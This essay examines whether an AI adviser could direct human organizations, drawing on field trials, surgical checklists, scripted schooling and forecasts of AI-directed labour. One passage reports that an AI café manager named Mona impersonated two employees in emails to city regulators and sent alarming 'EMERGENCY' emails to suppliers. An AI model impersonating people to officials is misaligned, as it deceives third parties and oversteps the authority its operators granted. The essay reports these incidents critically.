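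In 2023 OEFA had a large backlog. It hired dozens of temporary analysts and built an algorithm to distribute the cases. The algorithm solved a version of what mathematicians call the knapsack problem, which in its simplest form is to choose the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. For one analyst with C working days, this means choosing cases so as to

maximize Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢxᵢ ≤ C

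where vᵢ is the value of finishing case i, tᵢ is the number of days it should take, and xᵢ is 1 if the analyst gets the case and 0 otherwise. OEFA generated a hundred possible allocations and used the one with the highest projected productivity.

The trial covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The algorithm first produced a list of cases for each analyst. The researchers then erased the lists of the 39 analysts in the control group, and managers distributed those cases among them as they saw fit. Both groups therefore had cases of similar difficulty and urgency, and the main difference was whether the algorithm or managers had matched the cases to the analysts.

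Analysts who got their cases from managers had finished about 40 percent of them by the end of the year. For analysts who got theirs from the algorithm, the share was an estimated 5 percentage points lower. The evidence for this difference is moderate. The plausible range runs from a loss of about 10 points to no effect. The estimate without adjusting for differences between analysts and cases is 4.3 points and much less precise. The trial found no difference in the size of fines or in how often companies appealed, so the managers' analysts don't seem to have worked faster by doing worse work.

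Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. Suppose there are two complex cases and two simple ones. An experienced analyst needs 10 days for a complex case and 5 for a simple one, while a new analyst needs 30 and 6. If each analyst gets one complex case and one simple one, the new analyst finishes after 36 days. If the experienced analyst takes both complex cases and the new one takes both simple ones, they finish all four within 20 days. An algorithm that balances the number and difficulty of cases would produce the slower arrangement.

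OEFA's algorithm could hardly have avoided this problem. It used a case's complexity to estimate how long the case would take, and the agency had no data on things like how well an analyst wrote or worked under pressure. When OEFA ran the algorithm, it had not yet hired 34 of the analysts. Managers, by contrast, distributed their cases in August and September, when they could find out who was good at what.

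The trial may exaggerate the managers' advantage. Because the algorithm handled more than half of the analysts, managers had fewer than usual and could take more care over each. OEFA also cancelled seven of the 46 lists in the control group but only two of the 58 in the other group, which may have made the groups less comparable. Finally, the algorithm was an ordinary optimization program, whereas a superhuman adviser could have asked the managers what they knew about each analyst before assigning anything.

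OEFA also tested a milder use of the algorithm. In randomly selected cases, it showed analysts a suggested date for completing each stage, which they could ignore. This raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, but this estimate is also imprecise. The benefit was concentrated among cases that managers had assigned. The agency therefore seems to have gained more from software that advised analysts than from software that replaced managers' judgement.

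### A shop and a café with AI managers

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, began testing whether AI could do a manager's whole job. It put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents could send emails, make payments and take other actions by themselves, while people did the physical work.

Luna, an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude, managed the shop. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them over the phone and paid them, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. It also chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

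Luna also wrote an employee handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a written warning, and that repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna gave the employee warnings and extra training but took no formal action, because it had lost track of the handbook.

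Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and then consider whether the employee was a good fit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. It chose dismissal only after someone at the company told it about the earlier warnings. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would have acted much sooner.

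The same employee had also ignored direct orders. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that the employee once went to buy snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was watching the shop. A manager who is physically present can block the door, or at least watch the shop. Luna then quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

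Good employees also ignored some instructions. A clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) sometimes refused to check things in the back room because that would have left the sales floor empty. Luna also kept asking him to pick up a coaster that was really an electrical cover built into the floor. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and liked how flexible it was about time off. An employee interviewed in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) said the job was the easiest he had ever had. According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, other staff found it "nauseating" to work for an AI.

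The café's manager, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. It was good at setting up the business. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

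Day-to-day management went worse. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Someone at Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited memory, because old orders dropped out of the text it could process.

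Some of these mistakes wasted outsiders' time. The police sent back Mona's first application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. Mona also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to cancel an order. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a human should approve any action that affects others. That would add another clearance point, though probably a quick one. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, which is a stronger reason to require human approval.

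Neither business had made a profit by the time of these reports. The café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink within a few weeks of opening and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The shop had about $60,000 left in September. Petersson blamed some of the shop's losses on Luna's leniency and poor business sense, and running the AI cost more than the shop's revenue. Most new shops spend heavily at first, however, so the losses alone don't prove bad management.

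Andon Labs also had reasons to exaggerate how automatic the experiment was, since it now offers other companies a platform for running a business with AI agents. According to Ynetnews, the company said that people intervened only if the AI made an illegal or unethical decision, yet they intervened over the late employee because Luna was doing too little. The founders also opened Luna's bank account and had to approve large purchases, according to NBC News. Andon Labs legally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay, so the workers risked less by joining than they would have at a business that really depended on an AI.

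An oracle could not have done what Luna and Mona did, because it cannot spend money or hire anyone. This limit may not matter much for a small shop. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the shop's website, mentions dozens of decisions a day. Carrying out 40 decisions at two minutes each would take a person 80 minutes. The owner of an oracle could therefore get most of the same management by paying someone for a couple of hours a day.

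The more serious problems would affect an oracle too. It would not know that the café had no stove unless someone told it, and it could forget a rule if nobody kept a record. Better models should need less help with this. When Andon Labs gave other AI models the facts about the late employee, the most advanced ones also chose to dismiss the employee, while weaker ones hesitated more. But this tested their judgement about facts that people had already collected, and the shop's problem was that its manager had not put those facts together.

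### Which work a machine can direct

According to Lichtenberg, Petersson told a business conference that the company's agents did best in the simplest businesses, such as vending machines, and that shops and cafés were messier because they involved contractors, baristas and city regulators. The Alibaba and Peru trials suggest a more precise distinction. A picker's next step depends almost entirely on information the warehouse already has, such as the item's location. The system registers within minutes whether the picker has completed the step, and almost any other picker could do it instead.

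A mistake in picking or packing also usually spoils only one order. Packers at Alibaba followed instructions for 94.2 percent of packages, which is good enough when each package is separate. But if any departure ruins the result, the chances multiply, as in the Oakland calculation, and a plan with 20 steps followed at that rate would succeed only 30 percent of the time. Directing people in small steps therefore works best when the steps are independent, or when somebody checks each one before the next begins. Building a factory involves long chains of dependent steps, which is a reason for caution about forecasts that AI instructions could raise the output of physical labour tenfold.

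Work that depends on local knowledge is harder to direct, but how much harder depends on the kind of knowledge. Some facts are easy to supply once somebody asks. A list of the café's equipment would have prevented the order for eggs, and a good oracle would request one before planning a menu. Photographs could also help if the system identified objects more reliably, since it has mistaken electrical covers for coasters.

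What a manager knows about people is harder to collect. A manager in Peru may have sensed that one analyst could handle a difficult mining case and another could not, without being able to explain why. Even managers who could explain it might not want to write down that a colleague was unreliable. An oracle could learn some of this from records of past work, but a new employee has none, and more than 60 percent of the analysts in the trial had joined that year.

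In the cholera plan, software could direct each technician to the next water point and specify how much chlorine to add and when to come back. It could also suggest dates for the repairs, as OEFA's software did for legal cases. The ministry would probably do better to let a district manager decide which technician to send to a village that has already driven one away.

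## Evidence on plans designed for ordinary organizations

Alibaba saved time by giving its packers instructions they were likely to follow, even when a smaller box would have been better in theory. An oracle could likewise design a whole plan to suit the people who have to carry it out.

### Weighing a plan's value against its chance of success

Suppose a plan is worth V if it succeeds and nothing if any of its n steps fails. If the organization completes each step with probability r, independently of the others, the plan's expected value is

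V × rⁿ

This extends Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic by multiplying a plan's chance of completion by its value if completed. The best plan is the one with the highest expected value, which may not be the one that would be worth the most if completed. If an organization has a 95 percent chance of completing each step, a plan worth 100 with 40 steps has an expected value of about 13, while a less ambitious plan worth 40 with eight steps has an expected value of about 27, roughly twice as much.

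That ranking depends heavily on r. The 40-step plan is better if the organization completes more than about 97 percent of steps. At 99 percent, its expected value is 67, compared with 37 for the shorter plan. An oracle therefore needs a good estimate of how reliable its owner's organization is, and leaders who overestimate their staff's reliability will get a plan that is too long.

As with the clearances in Oakland, second attempts can make a large difference. If staff notice every failure and can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, the expected value of the 40-step plan rises from 13 to 90. But some steps, such as a surprise attack, allow only one try.

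### Plans that survive interruptions

A long plan is less risky if a failure destroys only part of the work. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches with 1,000 parts and whose customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora answers the phone, only the unfinished piece falls apart.

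Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption. He succeeds in about one attempt in 23,000, and each failed attempt wastes the work of adding about 100 parts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies, and about 90 percent of his attempts succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long per watch, but his shortcut undercounts Hora's work by about half, and an exact calculation gives roughly 2,000 times. If adding a part takes a minute, Hora finishes a watch in about 20 hours of work and Tempus in more than four years.

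With a 0.1 percent chance of interruption, Tempus would take only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Stable subassemblies therefore help most in organizations that are often interrupted, as many governments are when ministers change or budgets run out.

The cholera ministry could copy Hora by finishing one district at a time, with dosers, trained technicians and weekly tests in place before crews start on the next. If a new minister cancelled the plan after six months, the finished districts would still have clean water. If the ministry had instead bought all 4,000 dosers before hiring anyone, they would be sitting in a warehouse and no district would have clean water. But working in stages adds steps, so Hora has to fit 1,110 pieces together instead of 1,000, and the ministry would reach the last district later. Some projects, such as building a bridge or running a vaccine trial,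 also have no useful halfway point.

### Modular projects and one-off projects

If this reasoning is right, projects made of many identical units should go wrong less often than one-off projects. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final costs of 11,011 projects with their estimated costs at the decision to build. The table shows nine of the paper's 23 project types.

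| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share of projects more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |

They classified the first four types as modular. Modular projects went over budget by 12 percent on average, and the others by 54 percent. They also found that extreme overruns were rarer among modular projects. Among projects that exceeded their budgets, the chance of the final cost being more than k times the estimate falls roughly in proportion to k^−α, where α is 2.63 for modular projects and 0.97 for the rest. Doubling k therefore cuts the chance to about a sixth for modular projects, but only to about half for the others.

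The comparison is weaker than it appears. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no way to measure how modular a project was, and the four types they called modular are also the four with the lowest overruns. Roads did almost as well as pipelines but are in the other group. About half the projects in that group are IT projects, and without them its average overrun would be about 33 percent.

A low overrun shows only that the estimate was accurate, so an oracle could reduce overruns by making better estimates without speeding up construction. It might save more by finding a modular way to reach the same goal. A crew that has installed 200 wind turbines knows what usually goes wrong, whereas many people building a nuclear waste store have never built one before. But modular projects such as solar farms can't replace a nuclear waste store.

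### Surgical checklists

Hospitals have tested whether simple instructions can improve complicated work. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm that they have the right patient, have given any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and have counted the sponges.

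Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. The share of patients for whom staff took all six of the safety measures tracked in the study rose from 34 to 57 percent. If the six measures were independent and equally reliable, the rate at which staff took each one rose from about 84 percent to about 91 percent.

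Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist, starting in July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in a three-month period before the change and a similar number afterwards. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither drop was statistically significant.

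Differences between patients explain part of the gap between the studies. About 60 percent of the Ontario operations were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes, so most patients already had little risk of dying. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the death rate among Ontario's emergency patients also fell only slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

The Ontario result is also compatible with a modest benefit, since the plausible range for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. If the checklist caused the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. But the range excludes anything close to the halving of the death rate at the eight hospitals.

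Another likely reason is how hospitals introduced the checklist. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader for the project, support from management, training, and information about its own weak points. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the ministry did not require team training, and 37 of them started in the same month.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011. Most said teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it wasn't. One surgeon thought nurses did this because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Surgeons were often absent from the briefing. Many hospitals had also rewritten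 the checklist to fit their existing habits, which could remove the conversations it was supposed to start. Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited took part, so the interviews may overrepresent people with complaints. But the safety researcher Lucian Leape also doubted Ontario's nearly perfect compliance figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no control group and staff may have been more careful knowing that researchers were watching. A later randomized trial in two Norwegian hospitals, which Haugen (2018) summarizes, gives better evidence that the checklist can work. Complications fell from 19.9 to 12.4 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, though this could be due to chance.

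South Carolina tried to get similar results statewide. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues describe its voluntary twelve-part programme, which clinical and executive leaders ran together at each hospital, in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) reports that deaths after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent between 2010 and 2013 at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, and rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent at the other 44. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, but hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may be better at improving in general. The completion rate is also relevant to an oracle's owner, since only 14 of the 58 hospitals finished.

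Management can more easily make staff fill in a checklist than carry out the checks on it. At a Croatian hospital, staff filled in 78 percent of the surgical safety checklist in 2024 and 95 percent by May 2025, after a letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* relied on completed forms, so it cannot show whether staff made the checks.

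Even if staff follow a simple plan, it may not achieve its goal. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) describes a randomized trial with 60 pairs of health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. One group received eight months of coaching in using a childbirth checklist. Four months after the coaching ended, its staff were still completing 62 percent of the items, 1.4 times the rate in the control group, according to Harvard University's *Checklist and coaching program in India markedly improved childbirth care*. But both groups had 47 deaths around the time of birth for every 1,000 live births.

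In the formula, coaching increased r, but V turned out to be small. Perhaps many of the remaining deaths could have been prevented only with skills or equipment the facilities lacked. An oracle might have predicted this and recommended something else, such as faster transport to a hospital with a surgeon.

### Scripted lessons in Kenya

Detailed instructions can also help people with much less training than a surgeon using a checklist. Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya, sent complete lesson scripts to its teachers' tablets. The scripts told teachers what to say and when to clean the blackboard, walk around the room or praise a pupil. School heads, who also followed scripts, checked on each teacher twice a day and watched one full lesson a day. New teachers had ten days of training, and only 23 percent of primary teachers had a teaching certificate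 when Bridge hired them.

*Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) used a lottery to measure the effect of attending Bridge schools. More than 25,000 children applied for 10,000 two-year scholarships. Some winners went elsewhere and some losers enrolled anyway, so the researchers divided the difference in learning between the two groups by the difference in their enrolment rates. For example, if winning raised enrolment by 33 percentage points and winners ended up 0.3 school years ahead on average, enrolling would put a child about 0.9 years ahead.

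Over two years, primary pupils at Bridge learned an estimated 0.89 school years more than they would have at other schools, and pre-primary pupils learned an estimated 1.48 years more. The benefit was similar for pupils whose teachers had little experience or weak subject knowledge. The study found no sign that pupils had merely memorized more or become less creative.

Bridge got these results even though many teachers did not follow the scripts closely. In a survey by two teachers' organizations, 52 percent of Bridge teachers said they always followed the lesson guides, and 33 percent said they did so only "from time to time". Departing from the plan may do less harm in teaching than in work where one mistake ruins everything, because students can still learn something from a lesson that leaves the script for ten minutes.

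The lottery measured the effect of the whole school, so the gains cannot all be credited to the scripts. Bridge teachers had about 20 pupils each, compared with 34 in public primary schools, and they worked longer hours. Bridge also dismissed some teachers for absenteeism, whereas surveyors making surprise visits to Kenyan schools found teachers missing from class 47 percent of the time. Bridge could do all this partly because it paid its teachers a fifth to a third as much as public schools did.

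A ministry would struggle to copy that. In another Kenyan experiment, a programme to hire teachers on short contracts succeeded when a charity ran it but not when the government did, partly for political reasons. Bridge's parent company has since cut its private schools from 405 to 112 and now mostly provides services to governments, which keep control of teachers' qualifications, pay and conditions. Results from those governments' schools would be much better evidence of what scripts can do in an ordinary ministry.

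### Stating the aim or writing the script

Scripts work badly when their author cannot predict what the reader will face. Armies try to solve this problem with mission command, in which a leader states the aim and its purpose, and subordinates choose the means. For example, a captain might receive an order to keep the enemy from crossing a river until noon so that the rest of the brigade can withdraw. The captain can then move without asking if the enemy turns up at a different bridge, and will know there is no reason to stay if the brigade gets away by ten.

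The Prussian army developed mission command in the nineteenth century, when battlefields had become too large for one general to see or control. It requires long training, because subordinates have to choose a sensible method and guess what neighbouring units will do. US Army doctrine lists competence and mutual trust among its principles of mission command, and a US officer usually serves for more than 15 years before commanding a battalion. Between the world wars, the German army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men, trained many of them to do the job of someone one or two ranks higher. A minister can't introduce mission command just by ordering it, especially in a ministry that has punished initiative for years.

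An oracle might make detailed scripts work in changing conditions by revising them every day, using field reports. Whether this works better than mission command depends on how fast conditions change and how good subordinates' judgement is. Suppose a correct instruction has a 2 percent chance of becoming wrong each hour. An hour-old instruction is then right 98 percent of the time and a day-old one only 62 percent of the time. A subordinate who makes the right choice 80 percent of the time should follow the newer instruction but not the older one. In the cholera plan, conditions at a well usually change over days or weeks, so daily scripts could work well. In a battle, conditions can change in minutes, and the enemy may jam the radios that carry revisions.

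Bridge used a slower version of this method, testing pupils up to seven times a year in each subject and using the results to improve its lesson guides. An oracle could do the same overnight for every school, but it would depend on honest reports. If a technician ticks every box to avoid a manager's questions, as some Canadian nurses apparently did, the script will appear to be working. Constant revision also makes it harder for staff to learn by repetition, so a crew that gets a new procedure every morning may never become quick at any of them.

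The two methods can be combined. An oracle could write a stable script for ordinary days, explain its purpose, and let staff handle exceptions themselves or ask for help. It could also point out the few steps that nobody should change. Canadian hospitals rewrote their surgical checklists without good evidence on which parts mattered most, and Gagliardi and colleagues called for research on that question.

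### Whether a simple plan always exists

An optimist about oracles might argue that a superhuman adviser could always find a plan simple enough for its owner's organization to carry out. An organization can combine even 20 routines in millions of ways, so there are surely good simple plans that nobody has considered.

The campaign against smallpox shows how much a simpler plan can achieve. In 1966 health workers in eastern Nigeria did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues looked for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. This method became central to eradicating the disease. It worked because smallpox causes an obvious rash and the vaccine can protect people even when given shortly after exposure. An oracle can find a shortcut like this only if the facts allow one. The same shortcut would not work for polio, because most infected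 people have no symptoms.

Some goals require skills that instructions cannot supply, however well they are written. A clinic without a surgeon, for example, could not safely perform a caesarean section.

Other goals need many people even when each person's task is easy. Between 1980 and 1990, workers from the Bangladeshi organization BRAC went door to door and taught more than 12 million households to treat diarrhoea with water, salt and unrefined sugar. A mother could learn the recipe in one visit, but reaching that many households took ten years. An oracle could perhaps have shortened this by suggesting that BRAC use radio or ask mothers to teach their neighbours, though the workers also had to check that people made the mixture correctly.

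The need for consent can be just as hard to avoid. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of 38 states, however short and clear its text is. An adviser may find a way to reach the same goal through ordinary legislation, but a court could strike down the law.

A simple plan may also give up much of the advantage of having an oracle, and a rival can probably copy it more easily. In the example at the start of this section, the eight-step plan is worth only 40 even if everyone carries it out perfectly. If the organization raised its reliability from 95 to 98 percent per step, the 40-step plan would have an expected value of about 45. An owner with enough time might therefore gain more by improving the organization first, while one with a deadline of a few weeks would probably have to accept the simpler plan.

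## Forecasts of what AI-directed human labour could achieve

Before spending years improving an organization, an oracle's owner would want to know how much more ordinary people could do with ideal instructions. No trial can measure that yet, but *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, roughly estimates that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold.

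In their scenario, manual workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI system watches what they do and advises each of them in real time. It also uses the data to improve whole factories and to coordinate people on complicated projects. This system does much more than an oracle that only answers questions, but people still do the physical work.

### How the estimate reaches ten

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors.

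| Factor | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers switch to manual work |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. If we take the lower figures from their sources and assume no office workers switch, the product is about 2.6. The higher figures give about 15.

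Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough and write that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They set no date for the tenfold gain. They write that AI direction could spread "quite quickly" in principle, but that in practice this depends on human adaptability, regulation and other human factors. The estimate leaves out how long organizations take to change, so it is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. A tenfold rise would require growth of 58 percent a year over five years, or 8 percent a year over 30. American aircraft production grew faster than either rate during the Second World War, but it drew workers and materials from other industries, which a whole economy can't do.

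### How much better the best workers are

The first factor comes partly from wages, which range from $13 to $26 an hour for American labourers, and partly from studies of people doing similar jobs. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the average, about one in 740, produces 1.6 times as much. A similar study gives a figure of 1.9.

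David Manheim objected that assuming a bell curve rules out a fat tail, meaning a few workers who are many times better than the rest. He added that most studies measure kinds of performance that can't have a fat tail. Benjamin Todd replied that the studies he had seen usually found a bell curve, even when they measured output objectively, and that clear exceptions appeared only in relatively elite knowledge work. But he agreed that the true spread could be wider, because the studies miss things like a worker's effect on team morale.

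One of the note's own sources supports Manheim. It measures performance in dollars and finds that workers one, two and three standard deviations above the median produce 2, 7 and 25 times as much as the median worker. Replacing the first factor with 25 would raise the product from 12 to 150.

A 25-fold increase is probably far too high for manual work. A bricklayer cannot lay 25 times as many bricks as a colleague, and a fast worker on an assembly line has to wait for the next part. In jobs where a few people do earn 25 times as much for their employer, such as sales, some of the difference comes from having better customers, and AI cannot give everyone the best customers. The very high output of a few workers would raise the estimate only if it comes from methods that other people can copy.

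Experiments have so far found gains much smaller than a doubling. Alibaba's pickers, for example, improved by less than 20 percent. But nobody taught those pickers a better way to pick, so the experiment is weak evidence about real-time coaching by a much stronger system.

### Whether advice can close the gap between firms

The factor of three for better-run organizations contributes most to the estimate and is the easiest to doubt. Davidson and Hadshar took it from three papers on how much productivity varies between firms. An improvement of two standard deviations would make a firm 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They chose two standard deviations, instead of the three they used for workers, because AI would be slower to improve things like a firm's equipment.

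This discount may be too small. A top firm may also have a better location, a stronger brand or a patent. Economists often measure output in money, so a firm that can charge high prices looks productive even if it makes no more goods per worker. Top firms also tend to hire better workers, so the first two factors may partly count the same gain twice.

If advice closed only the part of a threefold gap that Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen attributed to management practices, about 30 percent, output would rise by about 39 percent (3^0.3 = 1.39) instead of 200 percent. The product of the three factors would then fall from 12 to less than six. Even a 39 percent gain may be too optimistic for a typical firm, since months of hands-on help from consultants raised productivity in the Indian weaving plants by only 16.6 percent.

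These figures describe firms that copy practices already in use, but a superhuman adviser might invent better ones. Ford did this in 1913 and 1914, when its moving assembly line cut the time to assemble a Model T chassis from about 12.5 hours to about 1.5. This eightfold improvement was achieved with ordinary workers, though it covered one stage of making one product and needed new equipment. Workers hated the line. Turnover at Ford reached about 370 percent in 1913, and the company then more than doubled its basic pay to $5 a day. Firms that adopt an AI system's methods might also have to pay workers more, especially if the system films them all day.

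### Whether there would be enough workers and machines

The number of manual workers could double only if half of all workers now had desk jobs and all of them switched. If 30 workers in every 100 had desk jobs, the manual workforce could grow by at most 43 percent. Some desk workers would probably choose unemployment over manual work. The scenario also assumes that AI has made desk jobs worthless. If only one government or firm could consult an oracle, those jobs would still pay well, and the oracle's owner would have to hire people away from them.

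The owner might also find it hard to learn what would persuade them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* introduces a podcast in which Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the same scenario. A reader commented that a superhuman AI could probably work out what it takes to make a chair, but might not be able to find out how much pay someone would want for digging trenches. The podcast also covers why authoritarian governments might have an advantage. One reason could be that they can order people into factories, though forced workers have plenty of reasons to work badly.

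New workers also need equipment. Suppose labour accounts for 60 percent of production and equipment for 40 percent, a common rough assumption. If the number of workers doubles and each becomes twice as productive, but the equipment stays the same, output rises by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3, instead of four. Even with the full threefold gain from better organization, output rises only about sevenfold.

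Davidson and Hadshar make a similar adjustment when they estimate how quickly robots could build more robots. They consider the sixfold gain from better workers and better firms too aggressive here, because new factories are hard to build quickly, and use a gain of two to four times instead.

Raw materials could also run short. The note argues that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or mined more. This is reassuring over several decades, but less so over shorter periods, because a new mine can take ten years or more to open.

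Davidson and Hadshar expect these human limits to last until robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. At that point, the supply of willing, trained people would no longer limit how much an economy can produce.

### Drexler's implementation capacity

In *The Platform*, the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, describes how AI could give people "general implementation capacity", the ability to achieve broad goals by creating complex systems and putting them to use. He divides this work into five overlapping stages and argues that AI can speed up all of them.

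In the design stage, people turn a vague aim into specifications and compare alternatives. AI could ask questions to clarify the aim and then propose designs. During development, engineers build and test prototypes, and AI could run the tests and correct the design faster. Drexler thinks AI could save time and money in mass production by using robots and by designing specialized machines that are faster and cheaper than robots. He mentions one kind that assembles more than 300 million copies of a single product a year.

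Deployment includes distributing the product, installing it and getting people to use it. Drexler expects AI to do most of this work under human direction. He also expects people to need very little training to use products that can explain themselves in conversation. The last stage is adaptation, when people discover problems and improve the system. AI could monitor performance and collect complaints. Each improvement would start the cycle again.

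Drexler does not say when any of this will happen. When he writes that AI "can" do something, he means that it could eventually, as it improves, and he expects progress to be slow at first. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says he is analysing what would follow under certain conditions, not predicting. In his framework, people would still choose among plans that AI systems had drafted and criticized, so an oracle's owner could use much of it.

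The later essay is also more explicit about organizations as obstacles. Drexler writes that bottlenecks "will often be broken", because AI can split jobs into parts that suit it, replace whole processes instead of patching them, and bypass inflexible organizations.

This is plausible when someone else is free to do the work. A new firm can take customers from a slow bank without changing how the bank works, but nobody can bypass the agency that issues banking licences unless the law allows another route. Getting other people's consent caused much of the delay in Oakland, but it is not a separate stage among Drexler's five. If the five stages took equal time and AI made every stage except deployment ten times as fast, the whole process would be only 3.6 times as fast, because deployment, the weak link, would then take up most of the time.

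### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow stages like this will determine how quickly AI transforms the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that the transformation will take decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

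The argument that AI is a normal technology separates three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, also divides adoption in two. Individuals have to learn to use the products, and organizations and laws have to change, which often requires many people to act together. Each stage has its own speed limit. Better AI speeds up invention, but it cannot by itself remove limits outside the AI system.

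American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but electricity did not make factories much more productive until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. A superhuman adviser could have explained these changes in 1885, but owners would still have needed better motors, new buildings and the money for both.

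Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024.

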